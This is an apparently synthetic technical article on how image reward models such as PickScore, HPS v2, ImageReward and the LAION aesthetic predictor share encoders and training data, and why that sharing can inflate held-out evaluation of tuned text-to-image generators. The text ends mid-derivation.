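# Shared encoders and training data among image reward models, and what they do to held-out evaluation

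## Image reward models and the use of a held-out reward

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a generated image, usually with its text prompt, and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the image. Researchers tune text-to-image generators to score higher on these models, and also use them to grade the tuned generators. The best known are ImageReward, PickScore, Human Preference Score v2 (HPS v2) and the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets.

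The target reward is the reward model that a team optimizes its generator against. A held-out reward is one that the team uses only to evaluate the result. Optimizing on one reward and measuring with others is called cross-reward evaluation. It costs far less than a study with human raters, but it rests on the assumption that the held-out reward does not share the target reward's errors. That assumption may not hold, because the common image reward models are built from a handful of pretrained networks and trained on overlapping data.

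### Diffusion models, CLIP and BLIP

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over a few dozen steps, with the prompt as an extra input at each step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so a user can generate several and choose.

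Scoring an image against a prompt takes a network that handles both. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one called CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector. A training batch of N pairs allows N² pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Afterwards the score of an image y for a prompt x is the inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant T:

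$$s(x,y) = T \cdot E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

A high score means that the text would make a plausible caption for the image. The score does not measure whether people would like the image, since the training task involved no human ratings. For example, a picture of a woman waving a six-fingered hand can match the prompt "a woman waving" quite well.

CLIP combines image and text only in that last inner product, after each encoder has reduced its input to one vector. BLIP, developed at Salesforce (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), can combine them earlier. Every block of its text encoder can include a cross-attention layer, which lets the representation of each word draw on image features. A final linear layer then predicts whether the text and image belong together. Li and colleagues made this task harder by favouring mismatched pairs that already looked similar. In principle,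 the design suits prompts that depend on details, such as which of two objects is red. BLIP can also encode image and text separately, as CLIP does, and Li and colleagues trained that mode with a contrastive loss much like CLIP's.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of two images for one prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. To build a reward model, researchers take a pretrained network such as CLIP or BLIP (the encoder, or backbone), have it output a single number, and fine-tune it until the preferred image in each pair tends to get the higher number. ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extracts image and text features with BLIP, combines them by cross-attention, and adds a small network that produces the score. PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), keeps CLIP's inner product and changes only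 the weights. HPS v2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model. Unlike these models, the LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and predicts a rating from 1 to 10 with a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder.

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. If the reward model f gives image $x_i$ and image $x_j$ scores for the prompt T (here the text, not the constant above), the predicted probability that a person prefers $x_i$ is

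$$P(x_i \succ x_j) = \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for a pair in which the person did prefer $x_i$ is $-\log P(x_i \succ x_j)$. Training minimizes the average over all pairs. Kirstain and colleagues write the probability as a softmax over the two scores, which is algebraically the same thing, and they add a target of one half each for ties.

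Suppose the model scores one image 1.2 and the other 0.4. The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring image is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the annotator preferred that image, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the annotator preferred the other, the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 and the gradient on the score difference is more than twice as large, so the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability change the weights most.

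The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to both leaves the result at 0.69, so a raw score has no natural zero. Its unit also varies from model to model. In a CLIP-style model with the constant at 100, the cap that Radford and colleagues set, cosine similarities of 0.220 and 0.212 also produce a difference of 0.8. A gain of 0.01 in cosine similarity on such a model can thus mean as much as a gain of a whole point on ImageReward. Comparing the raw sizes of gains on the target and held-out rewards therefore provides very little information.

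Fine-tuning CLIP on preferences does improve its predictions. On the test set of Kirstain and colleagues, the unmodified CLIP encoder predicted users' choices with 60.8% accuracy and PickScore with 70.5%. The scoring rule gives partial credit for ties, and a random baseline scored 56.8%. Human experts, who did not know what the original user had in mind, scored 68.0%. PickScore was more accurate than the experts, but it still makes many errors that a generator could exploit.

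### Ways of optimizing a generator

Best-of-N selection, the simplest method, generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest target reward. Xu and colleagues selected the best of 64. Selection changes the distribution of images that reach the user without changing the generator. The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-N selection it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Optimization pressure, measured this way, therefore grows slowly with N, while the compute required grows in proportion to N.

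Gradient methods change the generator's weights. Because a reward model is a differentiable network, one can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and carry that signal back through the decoder and the denoising steps. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the final image and sends the gradient back through some or all of the sampling steps. Using only the last step worked better than using all 50. On the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning baseline. At that speed, a generator can reach the extremes of a reward model within a short training run.

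Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradient. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions in which each step picks a slightly cleaner latent and the reward comes at the end. The algorithm generates images with the current model, scores them and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. It also penalizes KL divergence from the original model, to discourage the generator from drifting away from what it could already do. That divergence is intractable to compute for finished images, so the penalty uses an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps.

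Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, works on pairs. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid T)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid T)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one and β sets how strongly the loss ties the two together. This is the preference loss again, with the generator's own log-probability ratio in place of a reward model's score. Diffusion models do not readily yield these probabilities, so the image versions substitute terms based on the denoising error. The pairs can come from people. They can also come from a reward model, when a team generates two images per prompt and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.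 In that case the reward model is still the target reward, even though it never appears in the training loop, and a later evaluation with the same model is not held out.

### Overoptimization

All of these methods can overoptimize, which means raising the target reward past the point where true quality stops improving or starts to fall. True quality is whatever the evaluation is meant to measure, and it is usually approximated by careful human judgement. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the regime in which more target reward strictly lowers true reward. The broader definition also covers a plateau, where the target reward keeps rising but true quality does not.

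The clearest measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the team then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-N selection it followed

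$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the β of DPO. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. More preference data helps, but slowly. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, also for language models, the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that where data is the bottleneck one must square the number of comparisons to gain a factor of about 1.4.

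The effects of over-optimizing a reward are visible in generated images, so the evidence doesn't have to come from text models. Clark and colleagues found that generators improved on the aesthetic predictor at first, then collapsed into producing nearly the same high-scoring picture each time. After training on human-preference rewards, their model sometimes filled an image with detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Fan and colleagues saw over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes when they removed the KL penalty. A likely reason is that preference pairs cover only images produced by existing generators. Optimization moves the generator away from those images and toward ones for which no labels constrained the reward model's score.

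### Why researchers check with a second reward

The target reward cannot reveal this, since it goes up either way. The obvious remedy is to ask people, but Xu and colleagues, who call human evaluation the touchstone, say it is "limited by labor costs and hard to scale up". Gao and colleagues chose an artificial gold model for much the same reason, because the effects are small, each estimate needs many labels, and tracing a curve means repeating the measurement at many points. Fan and colleagues had eight raters compare two tuned models using sets of images drawn from 160 per model, but scored 5,490 images automatically to check a generator tuned on 183 prompts.

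Besides being inexpensive, a held-out reward seems to offer independent evidence, because the generator never received any signal from it. If the tuning had merely exploited quirks of the target reward, one would expect scores from a different reward model to stay flat or fall. A rise in both rewards therefore looks like evidence of real improvement, much as a good result on unseen test data suggests that a classifier has not simply memorized its training set.

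Gao and colleagues' experiment supports the practice less than it seems to. They too used one reward model to expose overoptimization of another, but their gold model had produced the labels, so its scores were correct by definition within that experiment. PickScore's scores do not define what is correct for HPS v2. Both models approximate human judgement, and both can be wrong about the same image.

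Work on image generators has used held-out rewards as a check since 2023. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on PickScore and evaluated it on HPS v2, calling the test "reward generalization" by analogy with generalization to new prompts. They reported that their method transferred "fairly well". In the same year, Fan and colleagues optimized ImageReward and also reported the aesthetic score. *PRDP* (2024) instead optimized the aesthetic predictor's score and evaluated on HPS v2 and PickScore, which were "not used during training".

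Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, turned the check into a metric called cross-reward generalization. They plotted the target reward against a held-out reward during training, and took a falling or slowly rising curve as a sign of overoptimization. By this measure, their own algorithm, TDPO, outperformed its competitors.

With that step, researchers began using held-out rewards to judge remedies for overoptimization as well as to support results. *PRDP* relies largely on higher HPS v2 and PickScore values as evidence that a stronger KL penalty protects the match between image and prompt. Zhang and colleagues used ImageReward scores to argue that their remedy, which periodically resets part of the network that estimates rewards during training, works better than a KL penalty. If a held-out reward shares the target reward's errors,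 a method that exploits those errors will appear to avoid overoptimization.

Zhang and colleagues describe their held-out rewards as "out-of-domain", but two of their three pairings use HPS v2 and PickScore, one as the target and the other as the judge. According to Clark and colleagues, both are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP encoder. The comparison still has some value, because the two models learned from different preference data and fine-tuning may have made them disagree on the images that matter. But a gain on the held-out reward could come from better images or from an error the models share, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

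A held-out reward model need not be free of errors, since none is, but it can confirm a generator's improvement only if the errors the generator exploits in the target reward do not also raise the held-out score. Whether a pair of models meets this condition depends partly on the encoders and training data used to make them.

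## What the reward models share: encoders, prompts, images and labels

Most of the provenance of the four common image reward models is public. Xu and colleagues describe how they made ImageReward, and Kirstain and colleagues describe how they made PickScore. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduces HPS v2. The main record for the aesthetic predictor is a blog post, *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022).

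In the table below, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 are the "large" and "huge" sizes of a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. OpenCLIP is an open-source project that retrained CLIP on public data. DiffusionDB is a public collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion and the resulting images. COCO is a set of everyday photographs with captions.

| | Aesthetic predictor V2 | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 |
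|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | BLIP with a ViT-L image encoder | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Encoder's pretraining data | 400 million web pairs, not public | 129 million images, most from LAION web data | LAION-2B web pairs | LAION-2B web pairs |
| Prompts | Not used as input | DiffusionDB | Written by users of a web app | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT; COCO captions |
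| Images | AI-generated images (SAC), logos, photographs (AVA) | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2; COCO photographs |
| Labellers | Raters in three separate collections | Annotators hired through a data company | 4,375 web-app users | 57 contractors |
| Labels | 176,000 ratings (SAC), 15,000 rated logos, 250,000 rated photographs (AVA) | 136,892 pairs | 583,747 training pairs | 645,090 training pairs |

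### Encoders and their pretraining data

PickScore and HPS v2 start from the same encoder. The aesthetic predictor uses a smaller CLIP model trained on different data, and ImageReward uses BLIP.

The pretraining data overlaps even where the encoders differ. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B, a collection of image–text pairs from the public web. About 115 million of the 129 million images used to pretrain the large BLIP model came from an earlier LAION collection, which LAION gathered from the same web crawl. LAION filtered both collections with a third encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, and kept only the pairs that it scored as a reasonable match. ImageReward and PickScore therefore learned to connect words with pictures from similar captions, even though their architectures differ.

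The aesthetic predictor depends on its encoder more completely than the other models do. It never receives the image, only the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces from it, and it consists of a single linear layer:

$$s(y) = w \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) + b$$

Training sets w and b and leaves the encoder alone. Deeper networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose the linear model because its ranking of LAION-5B images looked most appealing to the team. For any two images y and y′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

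$$|s(y) - s(y')| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert E_{\text{img}}(y) - E_{\text{img}}(y') \rVert$$

If CLIP maps images of a normal hand and a six-fingered hand to nearly the same vector, the predictor must give them nearly the same score. The same is true of any other linear model on that encoder with weights of similar size, whatever labels it was trained on. Fine-tuning the encoder, as was done for the other three models, can separate the two vectors, but only if the difference between the hands helps predict the labels in the training pairs.

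### Four separate sets of labels

The first aesthetic predictor, which LAION used to select images for training generators, was trained on about 4,000 images rated from 0 to 10. The table lists version 2, whose largest source of ratings for generated images is Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC). The SAC images come from Stable Diffusion and an earlier diffusion model. Version 2's photographs come from AVA, a dataset drawn from the website dpchallenge.com.

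Xu and colleagues chose 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, using an algorithm that compares prompts by meaning. Each prompt came with four to nine images. Annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts and split these rankings into pairs of images.

Kirstain and colleagues collected the labels in Pick-a-Pic from people who wanted the images. A user of their web app typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, so some prompts have many pairs. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of the examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times.

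HPD v2, the dataset behind HPS v2, has 107,515 training groups of four images, with each group ranked by one contractor. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 training comparisons. Wu and colleagues list their labellers as "Expert" when they compare datasets, but elsewhere they say these are average annotators without special training in art. A separate test set of 400 groups, each ranked by ten people, brings the total to 798,090 choices.

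By these accounts, no two of the four models share any preference labels, which rules out the simplest source of shared error, two models learning the same mistaken label. The models could still learn similar mistakes from different people. If both paid contractors and web users tend to pick the more saturated of two images at a glance, models trained on either group's labels will learn to reward saturation.

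### Overlapping prompts and images

ImageReward and HPS v2 both take prompts from DiffusionDB. About three-quarters of the training prompts in HPD v2, the dataset for HPS v2, come from there and the rest from COCO. The two models' datasets may therefore draw on some of the same prompts. Raw DiffusionDB prompts are full of style terms, with 28.5% containing "artstation", the name of an art website, and around 15% naming the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such terms and rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. ImageReward was trained on the original wording, so the two models' prompts overlap more in subject matter than in phrasing.

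Pick-a-Pic's prompts come from a separate group of users, whom the app's developers found through Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Facebook. These users may well have had tastes similar to those of the people whose prompts are in DiffusionDB.

The images overlap more. All of ImageReward's training images come from Stable Diffusion, and so do all of PickScore's if one counts Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 generated nearly half of the images in HPD v2. Wu and colleagues considered earlier datasets biased by their reliance on Stable Diffusion, and added real photographs and images from DALL·E 2 and CogView2 to reduce that bias.

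None of the three datasets contains images from generators released after mid-2023, such as FLUX.1, which many recent papers tune, so all these reward models are extrapolating when they score such images. Without labels for these images, a fine-tuned model relies mostly on the features it inherited from its encoder. Models that share an encoder are therefore likely to be most alike on these images, where nobody has checked them.

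### The PickScore and HPS v2 recipes

Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues not only chose the same encoder but also trained it in almost the same way.

| | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Loss | KL divergence between the label and a softmax over two scores | The same |
| Ties | Yes, with a target of one half each | No |
| Steps | 4,000, with 500 of warm-up | 4,000, with 500 of warm-up |
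| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate schedule | Linear decay | Cosine |
| Layers trained | No frozen layers mentioned | Last 20 of the image encoder, last 11 of the text encoder |
| Choice of settings | No search | Bayesian optimization |
| Preference data | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 |

Ma, Shui and colleagues show in *HPSv3* (2025) that this loss is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry loss that ImageReward uses, so it cannot explain any disagreement among the three preference models, except through its treatment of ties.

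PickScore and HPS v2 were each trained for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 512,000 pairs in total. That is 88% of one pass through Pick-a-Pic's training set for PickScore and 79% of one pass through HPD v2's for HPS v2. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight GPUs. In HPS v2, the first 12 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the first 13 of the text encoder's 24 kept their OpenCLIP weights. The short training and low learning rate suggest that both models retain much of the original encoder, although we can't tell how much from the training settings alone.

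The models differ mostly in their training data. PickScore was trained on the choices of people judging images for their own prompts, while HPS v2 was trained on contractors' rankings of images for other people's prompts. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues also gave less weight to examples with common prompts, to keep a few popular prompts from dominating. Wu and colleagues tuned HPS v2's settings for accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, so its accuracy on that set is probably slightly inflated.

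These differences were enough to give the two models different biases. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPS v2 gives higher scores to reddish images and PickScore to purple ones. A generator that drifts toward purple to raise its PickScore would not raise its HPS v2 score by doing so. But the paper also cites work showing that the popular reward models, including these two, tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail, so drifting toward such images would raise both scores.

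### Later models that reuse the labels

The separation of labels ends with HPSv3, the 2025 successor to HPS v2. It has a new encoder, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, but Ma and colleagues trained it partly on the older datasets:

| Source of HPSv3's training pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New HPDv3 comparisons | 652,000 | 43% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 23% |
| HPD v2 | 250,000 | 16% |
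| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 | 10% |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | 8% |
| Total | 1,522,000 | 100% |

Almost half of HPSv3's training pairs thus come from the datasets behind PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward. The 120,000 ImageReward pairs make up only 8% of HPSv3's training data, but they are close to nine-tenths of the pairs that Xu and colleagues collected. If ImageReward's annotators made a consistent mistake, HPSv3 was trained on most of the mistaken labels. It was also trained on more than ten times as many labels from other sources as from ImageReward, and these may or may not have corrected the mistake.

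Ma and colleagues used a filtering model trained on a small, carefully chosen set to decide which HPD v2 pairs to keep, which may have removed some bad labels. About 30% of HPDv3's images come from HPD v2, and the team also had newer generators produce images for 103,700 of the HPD v2 prompts. HPSv3 is therefore well separated from PickScore and HPS v2 in its encoder but not in its data.

Less is documented about other recent models. MPS, a preference model from 2024, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Ma and colleagues list a separate dataset for it, with 918,000 choices by annotators, so it appears to share an encoder family with PickScore and HPS v2 but not their labels. HPS v2.1 is a revision of HPS v2 that many papers now use instead. Shen and colleagues refer to an "HPDv2.1 training set", which suggests that the labels changed too. The HPS v2 paper documents only the original labels, so it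 is safest to assume that v2.1 shares most of what HPS v2 shares and that any further label overlap is unknown. UnifiedReward, a judge trained on pooled public datasets, also needs to be checked for overlap before a team treats its score as separate from those of models that may share its training data.

### Generators trained on Pick-a-Pic

Generators can also be trained directly on preference labels, without a reward model. Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO loss to a diffusion model, using image pairs labeled with human preferences. The 2024 paper *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* reports that the public Diffusion-DPO models were trained on more than 800,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. PickScore was trained on the first version. Kirstain and colleagues describe the second as an update of the same dataset,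 so it presumably contains most of PickScore's training labels.

When researchers score a Diffusion-DPO model with PickScore, the reward is held out only in the sense that nobody optimized the generator against it. Both models were trained with the same form of loss on much the same labels, so if Pick-a-Pic's users consistently chose the wrong image in some kind of pair, the generator learns to make images like the ones they chose and PickScore learns to reward them. A higher PickScore shows that the generator has learned the preferences recorded in Pick-a-Pic, but not that those preferences are right.

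Scores from the other models help show how much this matters. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares images from Diffusion-DPO with those from untuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a scorer scores the tuned model's image higher.

| Scorer | Win rate of Diffusion-DPO over SDXL | Shares with the generator's preference data |
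|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 72.6% | Most labels, prompts and image sources |
| HPS v2 | 73.3% | Stable Diffusion images |
| ImageReward | 68.1% | Stable Diffusion images |
| CLIP | 60.7% | No preference data |
| Aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | Some Stable Diffusion images |

HPS v2 does not show a clearly smaller gain than PickScore, which suggests that shared labels are not the main cause of the PickScore gain. However, HPS v2 shares PickScore's encoder, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real improvement than it would be if the encoders differed. ImageReward has a different encoder and different labels, and it still scores the tuned model higher on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so much of the improvement is probably real. The win rates are not directly comparable, because a noisier scorer's win rate will stay closer to 50% for the same improvement.

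The aesthetic predictor's score also changes little in other evaluations. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), Diffusion-DPO raises SDXL's mean ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.51 to 0.76, while the aesthetic score stays at 5.99. On two other sets of prompts, the aesthetic score rises slightly. The result also depends on the generator. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the aesthetic score falls slightly for SDXL, from 5.97 to 5.95, but rises for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 5.45 to 5.58. Because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, its score can stay flat even if the images are better for the prompts that users wrote.

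Successors to Diffusion-DPO complicate the comparison because PickScore can relate differently to each method in a table. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* introduces SPO, which trains its own preference model on the first version of Pick-a-Pic and uses it to rank images during denoising. The paper reports PickScore on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts for SPO and several competitors. PickScore was the target reward for two of these, DDPO and D3PO. It shares labels with SPO and with two other competitors, Diffusion-DPO and MAPO, which learned from the second version of the dataset, but the column of scores does not distinguish these methods from the two that targeted PickScore.

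Papers often point out which metrics their training did not use. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* cites gains on "metrics not used during training" as evidence of strong generalization. This description is accurate, but it covers only the last stage of training and leaves out where the metric's encoder and labels came from.

### What the generator shares with the reward models

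The aesthetic predictor and Stable Diffusion each influenced the other's training. Schuhmann reports that the developers trained Stable Diffusion V1 on the roughly 600 million LAION-5B images that the predictor scored 5 or higher. The predictor had itself been trained partly on SAC, which contains Stable Diffusion images.

Any bias in the predictor could thus have entered the generator before anyone tuned it. When Ma and colleagues used the open-source predictor to select photographs, they found that it was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 images labelled by their own annotators. If the original predictor over-selected paintings for Stable Diffusion's training set, the untuned generator would already tend to produce them, and a later optimizer would need to change it less to exploit the same bias.

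The aesthetic predictor can also influence tuning through the choice of training images. Xu and colleagues' ReFL method alternates between optimizing ImageReward and ordinary training on real images, which keeps the generator stable. The real images came from 625,000 LAION-5B pairs chosen by aesthetic score. Schuhmann lists a subset of exactly that size, with predicted scores of 6.5 or higher. An increase in the aesthetic score after ReFL could therefore come entirely from training on these images, rather than from optimizing ImageReward. If a paper using this setup described the aesthetic score as held out, it would be correct that the score was not the target reward, but the generator would still have been trained toward images the predictor scores highly.

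Some image generators also take their text encoders from the CLIP models that reward models are built on. Stable Diffusion 1 encodes its prompts with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and the aesthetic predictor uses the same model's image encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 uses the text encoder of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, the model that PickScore and HPS v2 start from. SDXL combines OpenAI's text encoder with a larger one from OpenCLIP, and FLUX.1 combines OpenAI's with T5, a language model trained only on text.

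The Stable Diffusion 2 case matters most for evaluation. Suppose the text encoder gives almost the same representation to "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube". The generator then cannot reliably produce the arrangement the user asked for. PickScore and HPS v2 start with the same weakness, and unless fine-tuning fixed it, they will not score the wrong arrangement lower. ImageReward has a better chance of detecting the error because it compares each word with the image through BLIP's cross-attention.

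### Evaluation panels in three recent papers

The provenance of reward models shows what a held-out set can and cannot reveal about a particular target, and three papers illustrate the range. Shen and colleagues introduced SRPO, which tunes FLUX.1-dev by gradient. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and steers the noise at each denoising step toward a higher reward. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SDPO, a reinforcement-learning method for generators that need only a few steps.

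| Experiment | Target reward | Held-out, same starting encoder | Held-out, different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward, Aesthetic Predictor v2.5 |
| NoiseTilt, aesthetic images | Aesthetic score | None | PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, VQAScore |
| NoiseTilt, text alignment | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score, ImageReward, VQAScore |
| SDPO, main comparison | Each of four rewards | None | None |

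In the SRPO panel, PickScore is the most similar to the target, assuming that HPS v2.1 kept HPS v2's encoder. ImageReward is more independent, although both its prompts and those in HPD v2 come from DiffusionDB. Aesthetic Predictor v2.5 is the least similar. Despite its version number, it is not a LAION release, and it uses a different encoder, SigLIP. Shen and colleagues trained on HPD v2 prompts and tested on the 3,200 prompts of the HPS v2 benchmark, which Wu and colleagues prepared in the same way, so the test prompts also resemble those the target reward was trained on.

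Shen and colleagues add their own metric, SGP-HPS, which is HPS v2.1's score for an image with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt minus its score with "CG Render" there instead. SRPO's training objective is the same kind of difference, between HPS v2.1 scores for a wanted and an unwanted description. A gain on SGP-HPS therefore shows that the optimization succeeded but provides no independent check. They also had people rate images for 500 prompts.

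The "cross-reward" experiment in the SRPO paper trains with unmodified CLIP ViT-H/14, PickScore and HPS v2.1 in turn as the target reward. Despite its name, it does not optimize one reward and measure with another. Realism and detail improved with all three targets, though less with plain CLIP. All three appear to start from the same encoder, so the experiment leaves the encoder fixed and varies the preference data, with none for plain CLIP and a different dataset for each of the others. This supports the conclusion that SRPO works with different preference labels. The evidence that it works with different encoders comes from a separate trial with Aesthetic Predictor v2.5.

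Hwang and colleagues explicitly define target and held-out rewards, and their panel for aesthetic images is the best separated of the four. None of the held-out rewards uses the aesthetic predictor's encoder, and VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to measure whether an image matches its prompt, is not a preference model. PickScore and HPS v2 are closely related, however, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between either one and ImageReward.

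The same rewards make a weaker panel when PickScore is the target. With the larger computing budget, NoiseTilt raised PickScore from 0.205 to 0.233 and reached the highest HPS v2 score of any method, 0.282 against 0.232 for the untuned generator. ImageReward also rose well above its starting value, but another method scored higher on it. VQAScore barely moved, from 0.801 to 0.802, although the experiment was meant to improve the match between image and text. With the smaller budget, PickScore was lower, at 0.222, but VQAScore was higher, at 0.821. One would expect this pattern if the extra optimization exploited something that PickScore and HPS v2 share, but also if both models value appearance more than VQAScore does, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

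Hwang and colleagues also applied their method to MixGRPO, a version of FLUX that others had already fine-tuned, and all the held-out scores went up. But those rewards were held out only if MixGRPO's developers hadn't optimized them either, so the audit has to include the generator's earlier training when a method starts from a fine-tuned model.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tuned SD-Turbo on the aesthetic score, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore. In their main comparison, they tested generalization to new prompts by training the generator on 45 animal names and testing it on scenes such as four wolves in a park or a dog on the moon. The comparison appears to score each tuned generator with the reward it was tuned on, so only the prompts are held out. A generator that learned to exploit its target reward on every prompt would do well on this test.

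Adding the other three rewards to that comparison would help, but more for some targets than others. SD-Turbo is a faster version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the generator, PickScore and HPS v2 all inherit the same text encoder, and ImageReward would be the better check on PickScore or HPS v2. The aesthetic target most needs a check. At eight steps, Zhang, Shen and colleagues raised the mean aesthetic score on the new prompts from 5.7 to 8.2. When Schuhmann scored the roughly 2.37 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B, only about 625,000 reached 6.5. If the two scores are on the same scale, the average image from the tuned generator scores far above nearly every image in that collection, in a range where the predictor had few ratings to learn from.

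## How a shared error raises a held-out score: a statistical model

Two reward models that share an encoder or overlapping data are likely to share some errors. A simple model shows how much those errors inflate a held-out score. It writes the target reward R₁ and the held-out reward R₂ as sums:

$$R_1 = Q + S + E_1, \qquad R_2 = Q + S + E_2$$

Q is the true quality of an image. S is the error that both reward models share, such as a bonus for saturated colours that careful raters would not give. E₁ and E₂ are private errors, each of which affects only one reward model. All four vary from image to image, and the statistical model assumes that they are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. It also assumes that one extra point of quality adds one point to each reward (equal loading).

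### Gains under best-of-N selection

Suppose a team applies best-of-N selection to R₁. Let k be the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. The selected image's target reward is then on average k standard deviations, or k·SD(R₁), above the mean. For any other quantity X that is jointly normal with R₁, an image that scores one point higher on R₁ has on average Cov(X, R₁)/Var(R₁) more of X. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain in X:

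$$\Delta X = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,R_1)}{\mathrm{SD}(R_1)}$$

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the same calculation to find how much true reward a language model loses when its reward model is partly wrong. Here Q has covariance Var Q with the target reward, because it is independent of everything else in R₁. The held-out reward has covariance Var Q + Var S, because it contains both Q and S. The gains are therefore

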